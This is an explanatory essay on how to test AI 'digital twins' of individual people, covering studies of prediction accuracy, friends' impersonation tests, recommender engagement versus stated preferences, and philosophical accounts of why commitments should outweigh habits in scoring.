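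Longer interviews helped only in predicting current beliefs, if at all. Going from five questions and answers to the full interview raised accuracy on those beliefs by about 5 points, though with only 54 people this could be chance. In the new scenarios, accuracy never moved more than 1 point from its starting level of 66 per cent. The full interview was the best length for only two of the 54 people on each topic. Removing the few most informative answers hurt predictions more than replacing later ones with unrelated text. On two of the topics, a longer interview made a model more confident in its wrong predictions.

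Models were worst at predicting whether someone would change their mind. On health care, GPT-4o got this right 49 per cent of the time, but it got the direction of a change right 89 per cent of the time. For one of the Qwen models, the figures were 33 and 84 per cent. The models tended to predict that people would keep their existing views.

This pattern makes sense because the direction of a change often follows from the scenario. Almost anyone who worries about privacy will prefer cameras that delete their footage sooner. But whether deleting it after two days is enough to change Teresa's mind depends on how much she cares about privacy compared with safety, and she may never have said. A tester should therefore include a baseline that always predicts no change. If most people's answers barely change, that baseline will score well on average while missing every change of mind.

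Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, tried to make descriptions of people more useful in new situations. They used conversations between users and AI assistants. A program writes a two-part description of the user. One part covers the current task, and the other covers general behaviour, such as how the user words requests and gives feedback. A language model then plays the user and compares the result with the real conversation, and the program revises the description. Ten revisions raised the average score from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10.

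That score is for recreating the conversation the description came from, but descriptions from a program trained this way also improved simulations of tasks the program had not seen. The weak point is the judge, a language model. Mehri and colleagues checked its scores against human preferences, but someone comparing two transcripts can't know what the user would have done next.

### The same average, a different pattern

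Teresa interrupts people in meetings, goes quiet when someone shouts, and is ferocious on the phone to Dan's insurer. Suppose observers rate from 1 to 7 how assertive she and Carol are in four situations.

| Situation | Teresa | Carol | People in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| A staff meeting | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Someone shouts at her | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| A shop overcharges her | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| An insurer refuses a relative's claim | 7 | 2 | 5 |
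| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two women have the same average and almost opposite patterns. The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that patterns like these are part of personality. *How Stable, Really?* explains that they contrasted an approach based on broad, stable traits with one based on the processes that produce behaviour in a given situation. In their account, a person has a stable profile of if-then rules, which psychologists call a behavioural signature. If someone shouts, for example, Teresa leaves the room, but if someone turns Dan down, she fights. *Micro-Discipline* gives the example of someone who stays calm under routine pressure but reacts strongly to what looks like social rejection.

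A model that correctly estimates Teresa's assertiveness as 4, and predicts 4 in all four situations, is wrong by 2 points on average. If it also accounts for how people in general respond to each situation, it predicts 4, 3, 4 and 5, and its average error falls to 1.5. These predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with Teresa's ratings, for the same reason that Glenn's predictions reached 0.91. But the model makes the same predictions for Carol. An agent built on it would be too timid with Dan's insurer and too quick to argue with the shop.

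Such patterns account for a large part of the differences between people. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* describes research in which Dutch and Italian students reported how they behaved in a wide range of situations. Differences in people's averages accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in their Big Five ratings, and patterns particular to each person for about another 12 per cent. In a study that added ratings by peers, both figures were about 20 per cent. A model that captured only these people's averages would therefore miss about half of what distinguished them from one another.

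An average also leaves out much of how a person feels and acts from moment to moment. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that only 18 to 33 per cent of the variation in momentary Big Five ratings is between people. The rest is within each person, although some of that is passing mood and measurement error rather than a stable pattern.

A person's behavior can depend as much on who is present as on what happens. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* argues that reminders of someone important to a person bring out a particular version of the person being reminded, and that similar reminders bring out similar responses over time. An interviewer who is a polite stranger will see how Teresa behaves with polite strangers. She can describe how she behaves with Dan, but then the model depends on her self-report.

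A long interview can capture Teresa's if-then profile if she tells stories that reveal it, but five trait scores can't, however accurate. To find out whether a twin has learned her profile, a tester needs to observe her at least twice in each kind of situation, because she might be quiet in one meeting only because she has a cold. The tester can then subtract her own average and each situation's average from the ratings of her behavior, do the same with the twin's predictions, and correlate the two sets of remainders.

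### Predicting what happens when people meet

The most direct test of a twin is to record its prediction, wait, and see what the person does. In Park and colleagues' economic games, which involved real money, the twins did no better than guessing the average choice. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a service that companies already offer, in which two people's twins talk first and the company recommends that the people meet if the twins get on.

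The researchers used 1,656 recorded video calls between strangers, each at least 25 minutes long. After each call, both people rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked the other. Many people had taken part in several calls, so the researchers could set aside one call between two people and build a twin of each person from their other calls. They gave each twin the person's age, sex, education, Big Five scores and three excerpts from those other calls. The twins of 355 pairs then had simulated first conversations, and each twin rated how much it liked the other.

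The researchers compared each pair's predicted average rating with the average the real people gave. They used a rank correlation, which measures how closely the predicted order of the pairs matches the real one.

| Source of the prediction | Rank correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.24 |
| The twins' simulated call | 0.28 |
| A transcript of the real call, read by the same model | 0.32 |
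| Questionnaires and ratings from people's other calls | 0.33 |

The simulated calls were nearly as informative as the real ones, and they added some information that the questionnaires and earlier ratings lacked. When the researchers replaced a pair's simulated call with another pair's, the correlation fell to about zero, so the model's predictions weren't based only on the descriptions of the two people.

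However, a matchmaker needs to know whether Teresa in particular would like someone. When two people had rated each other differently, their twins correctly identified who liked the other more only 53 to 54 per cent of the time, which could be chance. Picking whoever had given higher ratings in other calls was right 56 per cent of the time. The twins also gave much lower ratings than people did, averaging about 4.4 compared with 6.0.

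Telling each twin its owner's average rating from other calls corrected most of the harshness, but the twins then relied too heavily on that number. When the researchers gave them somebody else's average, the correlation between the twins' ratings and their owners' almost disappeared. A small statistical model did better, reaching a correlation of 0.38 on the simulated calls. The researchers trained it on other real calls to combine the twin's answers with its owner's questionnaire and rating history. Even this model relied mainly on the rating history to identify who liked whom more.

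The good result for simulated calls may not extend to encounters where people want different things. In a pilot with 1,030 pairs of negotiators, the same kind of model predicted how much people liked each other with a correlation of 0.52 when it used the real negotiations, but only 0.16 when it used negotiations between their AI twins. A simple statistical formula that used neither reached 0.23.

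This study comes closer to real life than a survey does, but the outcome is still a rating. Ye and colleagues don't show whether twins can predict who arranges a second call. Some of the calls used to build a twin may also have come after the one it predicted. A stricter test would use only earlier data and an outcome that requires people to give something up, such as whether Teresa spends a Saturday seeing the person again.

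### As the person changes

In 2036, a twin of Teresa built this year will still describe her as she is today. Some of that description should still be accurate. *Primary Emotional Systems and Personality* cites a review's conclusion that, unless people make an energetic effort to change, their personality will probably be much the same in ten years. But a twin also contains facts and opinions. If Dan moves out or dies, many of the twin's predictions about her will immediately be wrong, even if she is as conscientious as before.

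There is little direct evidence on how quickly twins go out of date. The most relevant result comes from Guo and colleagues, who had ten years of one volunteer's messages. They gave a model the most recent year, then the most recent two years, and so on, and measured how closely its wording matched the volunteer's. The match improved until the model had about eight years of messages, then levelled off and fell slightly. The model may have learned outdated phrases from the very old messages.

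This is weak evidence about ageing. It comes from one person, and the measure counts shared words, so a reply could score well while stating the wrong opinion. It also shows how far back useful data goes rather than how long a finished model stays accurate.

To measure how the twin ages, a tester would freeze it, ask Teresa the same questions every year, and compare how well the twin and her original answers match her new ones. Suppose her original answers match 80 per cent of the new ones after two weeks and 65 per cent after five years, while the twin's matches fall from 70 to 55 per cent. Both have lost 15 points, so the twin has aged about as fast as a copy of her old questionnaire. If it had lost fewer points, it would have captured something more lasting than the answers themselves. A two-week retest can't show how the twin ages, because few people change much in two weeks.

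### Would her friends know?

Another way to judge a twin is to test whether people who know the target can tell its answers from the target's. In an early study, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer out of the five. They succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

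The experts usually did better than chance, but they mistook a very old model's answers for Dennett's about half the time. Some of its answers were in Dennett's style but expressed views he would not have endorsed. The researchers warned against calling this a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The experts only read short answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

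In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built models of 12 people and had 114 of those people's acquaintances chat by text for three minutes with either the person or a model. The acquaintances knew they might be talking to a machine.

| Partner in the chat | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| Best model given examples in its prompt | 25% |
| Model fine-tuned on 500 examples, with a memory system | 25% |
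| Model fine-tuned on the full message history | 42% |
| The same model with a memory system | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

Acquaintances mistook the real people for machines in nearly three chats out of ten, so a perfect imitation would have scored 71 per cent, not 100. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, beat prompted versions of much larger models. The larger models sounded too polished and enthusiastic, while the fine-tuned ones tended to change the subject abruptly.

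Strangers are much easier to fool than friends. Guo and colleagues had seven friends of their volunteer rank the volunteer's real replies alongside the models' replies, and the friends put the real one first more often than any model's. Five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer preferred one model's replies to the real ones. A company that tests its twins on paid strangers therefore mostly measures whether the twins sound human.

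Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task, in which a friend chats with the target and an impersonator at the same time and has to say which is which. They first tried it without AI. In ten groups of three, students who knew each other well took turns in the three roles and discussed problems such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. After up to ten minutes, the judges identified their friend in only 17 of 30 rounds, a result that guessing could easily produce. Those who chose wrongly were 72 per cent confident on average.

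They then recruited 20 friends of the team member whose messages they had used to build a replica. The friends did not know that an AI was involved. Judges chose the replica over another friend imitating the team member in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the team member himself over the replica in 13 of 20. When asked afterwards, six of the 20 friends said they had suspected that a player might be an AI.

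Twenty rounds are too few to show whether the replica passed. If friends couldn't tell it from the real man, they would pick it about half the time, and they picked it in 7 of 20 rounds. That isn't significantly different from half, but the results are compatible with friends recognising him anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 65 per cent, a study would need about 85 rounds to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference from half.

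The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Several thought the replica overdid the man's habits, using too many emojis and saying "Yo bruh" three times. It brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no clear reason, and ignored a mention of New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party. When one judge insulted it, it didn't react, and the judge said the real man would have pushed back. The replica could not have learned this if-then rule from the man's average level of agreeableness.

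The Dennett study, *IMPersona* and the game by Wellyanto and colleagues all used models that are now far behind the best. Newer models would probably do better, particularly at avoiding repetition.

### A voice without the views

Friends can only catch the mistakes they look for. In interviews after the all-human games, Wellyanto and colleagues found that most groups had relied on word choice, small habits such as typos and emojis, and how diligent or sociable someone seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. The game encouraged this, since players could lose their prize for asking personal questions, and few people have settled views on topics such as elephants on skyscrapers. A replica could therefore win every game without matching how the person would vote in an election.

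One question in Guo and colleagues' study shows how a reply's voice can outweigh its content when judges rate likeness. Asked about life in big and small cities, the volunteer had chosen big cities because of the people one meets there. A fine-tuned model's reply was that the question was tough and both had their appeal, and it ended by asking the question back. A model with access to old messages but no fine-tuning correctly answered that it leaned towards big cities. The judges ranked the evasive reply slightly above the correct one (an average of 3.33 against 3.67, where lower is better). This is a small difference on a single question, but across the study fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, access to old messages helped most with opinions, and models with both did best.

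Ye and colleagues tried two ways of making their twins talk more like their owners: fine-tuning on people's speech, and "steering", which adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes. In the test they had planned in advance, this didn't improve predictions of who would like whom, and in a later round it made them worse. The fine-tuned twins repeated whole sentences in about 70 per cent of their calls, so the worse predictions may have come from clumsy methods, and a good imitation of someone's voice might do no harm. Still, neither result suggests that a twin that sounds like Teresa will choose like her.

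A tester can test views and voice separately. To test views, Teresa and her twin could each answer ten questions on which she disagrees with most people like her. An editor would rewrite all the answers in the same plain prose, keeping the opinions and reasons, and Dan, Luis and an old friend would try to pick out hers. To test voice, the tester would tell the model what Teresa thinks and ask it only to put this in her words.

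Teresa's friends will sometimes choose the twin's answer because they don't know what she thinks. Luis has never heard her talk about Dan's care, so he might well prefer a sensible paragraph about finding Dan a good residential home. Teresa should read the answers too, because she would reject that paragraph even if it sounded like her.

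## Why can a model predict habits well and still miss commitments?

A model of Teresa that recommends a good residential home for Dan has got her badly wrong, but the mistake may barely lower its score. Most tests report an average over many questions, and few are likely to involve anything the person would make sacrifices for. A model can therefore score well by predicting Teresa's habits while getting her commitments wrong, and even outscore a model that gets all of them right.

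### Ninety-five habits and five commitments

Suppose a test of an AI model of Teresa has 100 items. Ninety-five concern habits, such as what she buys on a Friday or how she signs her emails, and five concern commitments, such as whether she would take the job in Columbus.

| | Habits (95 items) | Commitments (5 items) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 20% | 86.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 100% | 81% |

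Model A gets 0.9 × 95 + 0.2 × 5 = 86.5 items right on average, and Model B gets 0.8 × 95 + 5 = 81. A builder who goes by the total will choose Model A, which is wrong about four of the five things that matter most to Teresa.

Model A scores 10 points higher on habits and Model B scores 80 points higher on commitments, so they tie when there are eight habit items for every commitment item. Model B would score higher overall only if at least 12 of the 100 items concerned commitments.

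For some purposes, the model that scores higher on the test is the right one. A petrol station deciding how many scratch cards to stock should use Model A. But if the model is going to answer Teresa's email, Model B's mistakes are mostly minor, while one of Model A's could cause Dan to lose his home.

The 95 and 5 are invented, but real tests can be just as lopsided, as Kinzinger and Hartmann's was. A test that drew its items at random from a person's records would probably be even more lopsided. Suppose Teresa's phone and bank card record 40 small choices a day, or 14,600 a year, and one choice in the year forces her to weigh a salary against Dan. A random sample of 100 choices would include that one less than 1 per cent of the time.

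Training data have the same imbalance. When a model is fitted to minimise average error, slightly better predictions of thousands of purchases reduce that error more than a much better prediction of one job offer. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) add in *The Inversion Problem* that the things people do most often are also likely to be the things they do most quickly. The most plentiful data about a person therefore tend to record their most automatic behaviour.

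Commitments also produce routines, so it is easy to mistake predicting a routine for capturing the commitment behind it. A model can predict Teresa's Monday call to the pharmacy from the calendar alone, without learning why she makes it. An item tests a commitment only if the habit and the commitment would lead her to do different things. Such situations are rarer than those that merely involve Dan.

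The example assumes that the two models have opposite strengths. If the model that best predicts habits is usually the best on commitments too, choosing by the average will still give the right one. The studies of twins described so far don't show whether this is the case, because they didn't score habits and commitments separately.

### The same behaviour, different values

Even complete records can't reveal Teresa's values on their own, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program uses a person's actions to infer what they are trying to achieve.

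We can describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function lists how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into actions, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Teresa, for example, refuses jobs in Columbus and buys a scratch card on Fridays. Each row below gives a reward function and a planner that together explain both facts.

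| What Teresa values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Keeping Dan at home, and the thrill of the lottery | She picks what she values most |
| Keeping Dan at home, and saving her $5 | She chooses well on big decisions but gives in to impulse at the till |
| The higher salary, and saving her $5 | She always picks what she values least |
| Nothing at all | She does these two things whatever she values |

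The second row is Teresa's own account. The third is absurd but fits her behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would turn those values into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner like the one in the last row produces the behaviour regardless of the values. Watching her in more situations doesn't rule out the last row, since someone can extend it to cover each new action.

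Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Teresa's behaviour contains enough information to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The last row adds almost nothing to that description except an instruction to ignore her values, so it is among the simplest explanations. The third row is the first with both parts reversed, so the two are about equally long. Teresa's own account needs extra information about which of her choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. A program that looked for the simplest explanation would therefore tend to choose the last row over the true one.

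The claim that a sensible account must be longer is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. For instance, people have trouble specifying even well-known biases precisely, and different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. An account's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which Teresa's own account was the shortest.

A bigger limit is that the proof applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people go wrong, and every real observer assumes something. People routinely judge that a friend is acting against her own interests, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. A tester can rule out the third row by assuming only that people don't systematically choose what they value least.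 Asking Teresa also helps, but her answer is itself behaviour, and it is evidence about her values only if the tester assumes that she is honest and knows what she values.

The result also doesn't matter if a model only has to predict, since all four rows predict the same refusals and purchases. It matters when a model acts for her. An agent acting on the first row would add a scratch card to her Friday shopping, while one acting on the second would leave it out.

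Programs usually deal with the ambiguity by assuming that people choose better options more often, with some random mistakes. In the common version, the odds of choosing one option over another are e raised to the difference in their value. If Teresa buys a scratch card on 50 Fridays out of 52, the odds are 25 to 1, and the program calculates that buying is worth about 3.2 units more to her than not buying. She has also refused two jobs out of two. Someone who didn't care either way would do that one time in four, so the program has only weak evidence that she values living with her brother, compared with strong evidence that she values the lottery. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this method gives wrong results when people repeat the same mistake, because it treats mistakes as random and habits aren't.

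### Predicting behaviour while hoping for something else

Kleinberg and colleagues describe an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and so keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out and orders bigger bags. It has predicted the owner's eating correctly, but the owner would now like it removed.

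They call this an inversion problem. The goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so the state has to be inferred from behaviour. A submarine's crew does something similar with sonar, using physics to turn the return times of sound waves into distances. The pantry would need a psychological theory of why people eat things they would rather not eat. Without one, more data on Doritos would improve its predictions without showing what its owner wants.

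The problem also affects programs that learn from experts. Baseball umpires call a strike zone that is wider and shorter than the one in the rulebook, so a program trained on their calls would learn the wrong zone. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift, but programs trained on their diagnoses typically have no record of how long the doctor had been working. If Teresa answers most of her email at ten at night, when she is tired and curt, a model trained on it will be curt too. That is correct if the model is meant to imitate her emails, but it is a fault if the model is meant to advise her nephew.

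Kleinberg and colleagues use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. A tester can still compare what a system gives people with what they say they want. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study by Agan and colleagues (2022) that made this comparison on Facebook. Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, placed posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts by friends from their own group and from the other group about equally.

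Kleinberg and colleagues favour the explanation that people scroll through posts almost automatically and show biases they wouldn't endorse. Users think harder about whom to befriend, and the algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show the same pattern. Time pressure also seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version. This is reasonable evidence, although the two algorithms differ in more than how carefully people use them.

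Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, ran a similar comparison on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm predicted which tweets a user would reply to, retweet or linger over. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

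| Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet users wanted the tweets it selected only slightly more than the most recent ones, and they wanted its political tweets less. The gap between engagement and stated preference is therefore small and limited to part of what people read. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

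Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the ten tweets that each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This is the opposite of the Facebook result, where asking people reduced the bias towards their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may deliberately prefer their own political side. Users also had only about 20 tweets to choose from, which may have included few civil posts from their opponents. Either way, what people say they want is not necessarily wiser than what they click on.

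*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) helps to explain how a company could miss the gap for a long time. It sets out a mathematical model of users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want. In the model, some users have long sessions and get very little out of them, and a series of changes to the site can steadily raise engagement until users suddenly stop using it altogether. Whether more engagement makes users happier depends on how the content changes, so a company can't tell from engagement figures alone.

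### Values or style in personalised chatbots

Chatbot developers face the same difficulty when they fit a language model to one user's preferences. They typically show the user several replies and record which one they pick. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), such choices reflect the task and the user's expertise, culture and situation as well as their values. Teresa may pick the shorter of two replies about home care because she agrees with it, or because it is easier to read on her phone at a bus stop.

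*PRISM-X* (2026) tests whether people prefer models personalised for them. Each participant talks to four models side by side. One is unmodified, one is fine-tuned on many people's preferences, one has extra weights fitted to the participant's own earlier choices, and one is personalised through its prompt. In one of the four conversations, the participant brings up something important to them or something that represents their values. They rank the models by preference and by how likely each is to know their preferences.

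This design is better than most because it includes serious subjects and asks the person the model is supposed to fit. But a high ranking in a conversation about values doesn't prove that the model has learned the person's values. Teresa might rank a reply about Dan first because it doesn't gush. To separate the effect of values from that of style, the replies would have to differ in their priorities and match in style.

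A different approach is to start from the person's values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds a profile of each user from a questionnaire based on a later version of Schwartz's theory, which has 19 values instead of ten. It argues that records of past interactions capture behaviour in particular contexts, while a profile of values can apply to situations the user has never faced. That is plausible, and it would address the weakness that Li and colleagues found when they gave models an interview on one policy and asked about another. But a profile is still a self-report, and it is very general. Plenty of people who put benevolence first would take the job in Columbus, perhaps to pay for their brother's care.

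*Behavior Latticing* (2026), which cites Kleinberg and colleagues, tries instead to infer users' motivations from their unstructured interactions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here, so any such method must assume something about how motives lead to actions. That assumption may be right, but the interactions alone can't confirm it.

### Why some attitudes might count as deeper

So far we have assumed that Teresa's promise reveals more about her than her scratch cards do. Several philosophers have tried to explain why it might.

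Harry Frankfurt argues in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their desires. Teresa has a first-order desire for a scratch card and a second-order desire not to want one. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act their will. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be your will. Teresa wants her dislike of the lottery to determine what she does on Fridays, but her desire for a scratch card does instead.

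Frankfurt's best-known example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. Teaching notes from Pomona College explain that this addict's will isn't free, because it isn't the will he wants to have. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. A wanton can still be intelligent and plan well. A model trained only to predict what Teresa does next effectively represents her as a wanton, because it captures which desires she will act on but not which ones she wants to act on.

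Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire, a desire about a desire, is still only a desire. If Teresa wants a scratch card but also wants to stop wanting them, it isn't obvious why the second desire represents her better than the first. She could have a third-order desire about both of them, and so on without end. Watson instead distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see no value in doing it. On his account, a person's judgment of what is worth doing is what represents them.

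In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), Charles Taylor distinguishes two ways of evaluating desires. In weak evaluation, people work out which option they would like more, as when they choose between two holidays. In strong evaluation, they judge the desires themselves as admirable or shameful. Teresa uses weak evaluation when she chooses between soup and lasagne. If she imagines moving to Columbus, she expects to miss Dan, but she also thinks the move would make her someone who walks out on her brother.

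These accounts can disagree about a case. Somebody might judge that giving half their salary to charity is the best thing to do, as Watson's account requires, without wishing to become a person who wants to do it. But none of the three accounts measures an attitude's depth by how often it shows up in behaviour, or requires it to be the strongest impulse at the time. Deep attitudes also needn't be moral. Frankfurt says explicitly that second-order volitions don't have to express a moral stance, so a man who has given up everything for chess can be as committed as Teresa.

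### What people think makes someone who they are

Psychologists have asked people which changes would make somebody a different person. In one experiment in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 209 Americans imagined pills that each permanently removed a single trait and left the rest of the mind unchanged. They rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (completely different).

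| What the pill removes | Average change to the person |
|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7% |
| Other personality traits | 51.8% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% |
| Memories | 39.2% |
| Perception | 37.7% |

Losing empathy for people who suffer scored 64.3 per cent, while no longer enjoying a favourite food scored 28.4 and forgetting how to ride a bike scored 20.4. A test of things like food preferences would therefore concentrate on what people consider least important to who someone is.

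Strohminger and Nichols found much the same with other stories. When 118 people were asked which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation, they chose honesty in 89 per cent of the pairs that included it and messiness in 6 per cent. When 79 people imagined meeting an old friend after 40 years, moral changes again seemed to alter the friend most. FORRT's *The essential moral self* records that Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the research in 2025. The pattern may also extend outside the laboratory. A comment in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* describes a study by Strohminger in which relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which affects moral judgment, reported losing the patient's "true self" more acutely than relatives of Alzheimer's patients did.

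These results support giving moral traits a lot of weight, particularly in a replica meant for a person's family, but they give less support to the idea that endorsement is what matters. Frankfurt's theory might predict that removing a smoker's wish to quit would change the smoker more than removing the craving, yet participants rated the two about equally, at 36.4 and 38.9 per cent. Participants also rated traits that most people share, such as empathy, rather than specific commitments like one woman's promise to her mother. "Conscientiousness" counted as a moral trait (61.1 per cent), so a model that gets someone's Big Five scores right may already capture part of what participants cared about.

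### The case for judging people by what they do

One can seriously argue that Model A is the better model of Teresa. People like to think well of themselves, and it is flattering to have a commitment. Suppose Teresa told her interviewer that she valued honesty above everything, but lied to her manager every week about when she had left work. A model that predicted the lies would capture something about her that her own account left out. Years of small choices made when nobody was watching may be better evidence of what she values than two hours of talking about herself.

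Economists who infer preferences from choices reason in a similar way. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this is often a good approximation, but add that people who fail to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Habits can also be wise. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that automatic responses are sometimes much better than deliberate ones in familiar, predictable surroundings. A commitment also consists largely of routine, so a sister who would give up any job for Dan but never remembered his prescription would not be looking after him.

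People's actions can even show better values than the ones they profess. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses an example in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Huck has helped his friend Jim escape from slavery. He sincerely believes this is wrong and decides to turn Jim in, but when the moment comes he can't do it. A model built from Huck's principles would wrongly predict that he turns Jim in, and most readers would say it also misrepresented his character.

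The public doesn't always see a person's professed commitments as their real self. The Oxford Uehiro Centre discusses a man named Pierpont, whose church had taught him to disapprove of his own homosexual desires. According to the philosopher Joshua Knobe, members of the public tend to say that the desires are his real self. Most philosophers have held that people's values and commitments define them, which would mean that his disapproval reflects his real self.

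This argument is right that professing values isn't enough, but that doesn't mean every action should count equally. Teresa's two refusals of work in Columbus are conduct too, so someone who judges her by her conduct still has to decide how much weight to give them against 50 scratch cards. The cards cost her about $250 a year, while the job she is considering now would pay $15,000 a year more. If she turns it down, that choice is better evidence of what she values than a year of Friday scratch cards, even for someone who ignores everything she says. Her weekly lies about when she left work are different because they do conflict with what she claims to value, and a good model should predict both the claim and the lies.

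A more troubling objection is that "what Teresa really cares about" may describe the observer more than Teresa. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad, and what they considered good depended on their own moral values. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the experiments with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, for example from sexist to egalitarian or from atheist to religious, and rated on a nine-point scale how far each change was the person's true self emerging.

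| | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservative participants | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The political effect was much larger than in the original experiment. The preference for good changes was less consistent from story to story. In the story about a boss, more participants saw the true self in the change for the worse (233) than in the change for the better (180, in a group of similar size).

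In these experiments, people judged strangers they knew almost nothing about, so they had little to rely on except their own values. Dan and Luis know a great deal about Teresa and may project their own values onto her less, though the experiments didn't test that. An observer can also apply the definition of a commitment used here without deciding what Teresa's true self is.

A tester can still project their own values onto Teresa when choosing the 100 items and sorting them into 95 habits and five commitments. A tester who admires loyalty would put her promise about Dan among the five. A tester who admires ambition might read the same refusals as a fear of change, count them as habits, and look for her real commitments in the accountancy course she started at 30 and never finished. Model B's perfect score depends on which tester wrote the test.

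## How could a test give commitments their due weight?

The easiest way to fix the 100-item test is to report separate scores for habits and commitments. Model A gets 90 per cent on habits and 20 per cent on commitments, while Model B gets 80 and 100. Anyone choosing a model to answer Teresa's email can then see the danger in Model A.

A builder who compares hundreds of versions automatically will still want a single number. Giving commitments half the weight lowers Model A's score from 86.5 to 55 per cent (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20) and raises Model B's from 81 to 90 (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 100). Any weight above a ninth puts Model B ahead. A tester can report that threshold and let readers decide whether commitments deserve more weight than that.

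Five items can't support much confidence in either model, though. Model B's perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 48 per cent. A model that guessed at random on five yes-or-no questions would get them all right one time in 32, and if a company tried 20 such models, there would be a 47 per cent chance of at least one perfect score. Weighting makes this worse, because when commitments carry half the weight, one lucky guess about a commitment is worth 10 points, as much as 19 habit items.

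The tester needs more questions about what Teresa is committed to, and they should cover more than one promise. Adding more people instead, with five items from each of 200, would show how well a method handles commitments in general, but Teresa's own model would still have answered only five.

### Weights from Teresa's own ratings

The tester could let Teresa set the weights by rating how important each item is to her. The model's score would then be the total of her ratings for the items it got right, divided by the total for all items. This score depends heavily on how she uses the rating scale.

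| Her average rating (habits, commitments) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 84.9% | 81.5% |
| 3 and 9 | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| 1 and 10 | 65.9% | 86.9% |

If Teresa tends to call most things fairly important, Model A still wins. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) similarly object that when surveys ask people to rate principles, the ratings don't clearly show how much of one thing a person would give up for another. It would be better to ask Teresa how many wrong predictions about her shopping would be as bad as one wrong prediction about the job in Columbus. If she answers 50, each commitment item gets 50 times the weight of a shopping item.

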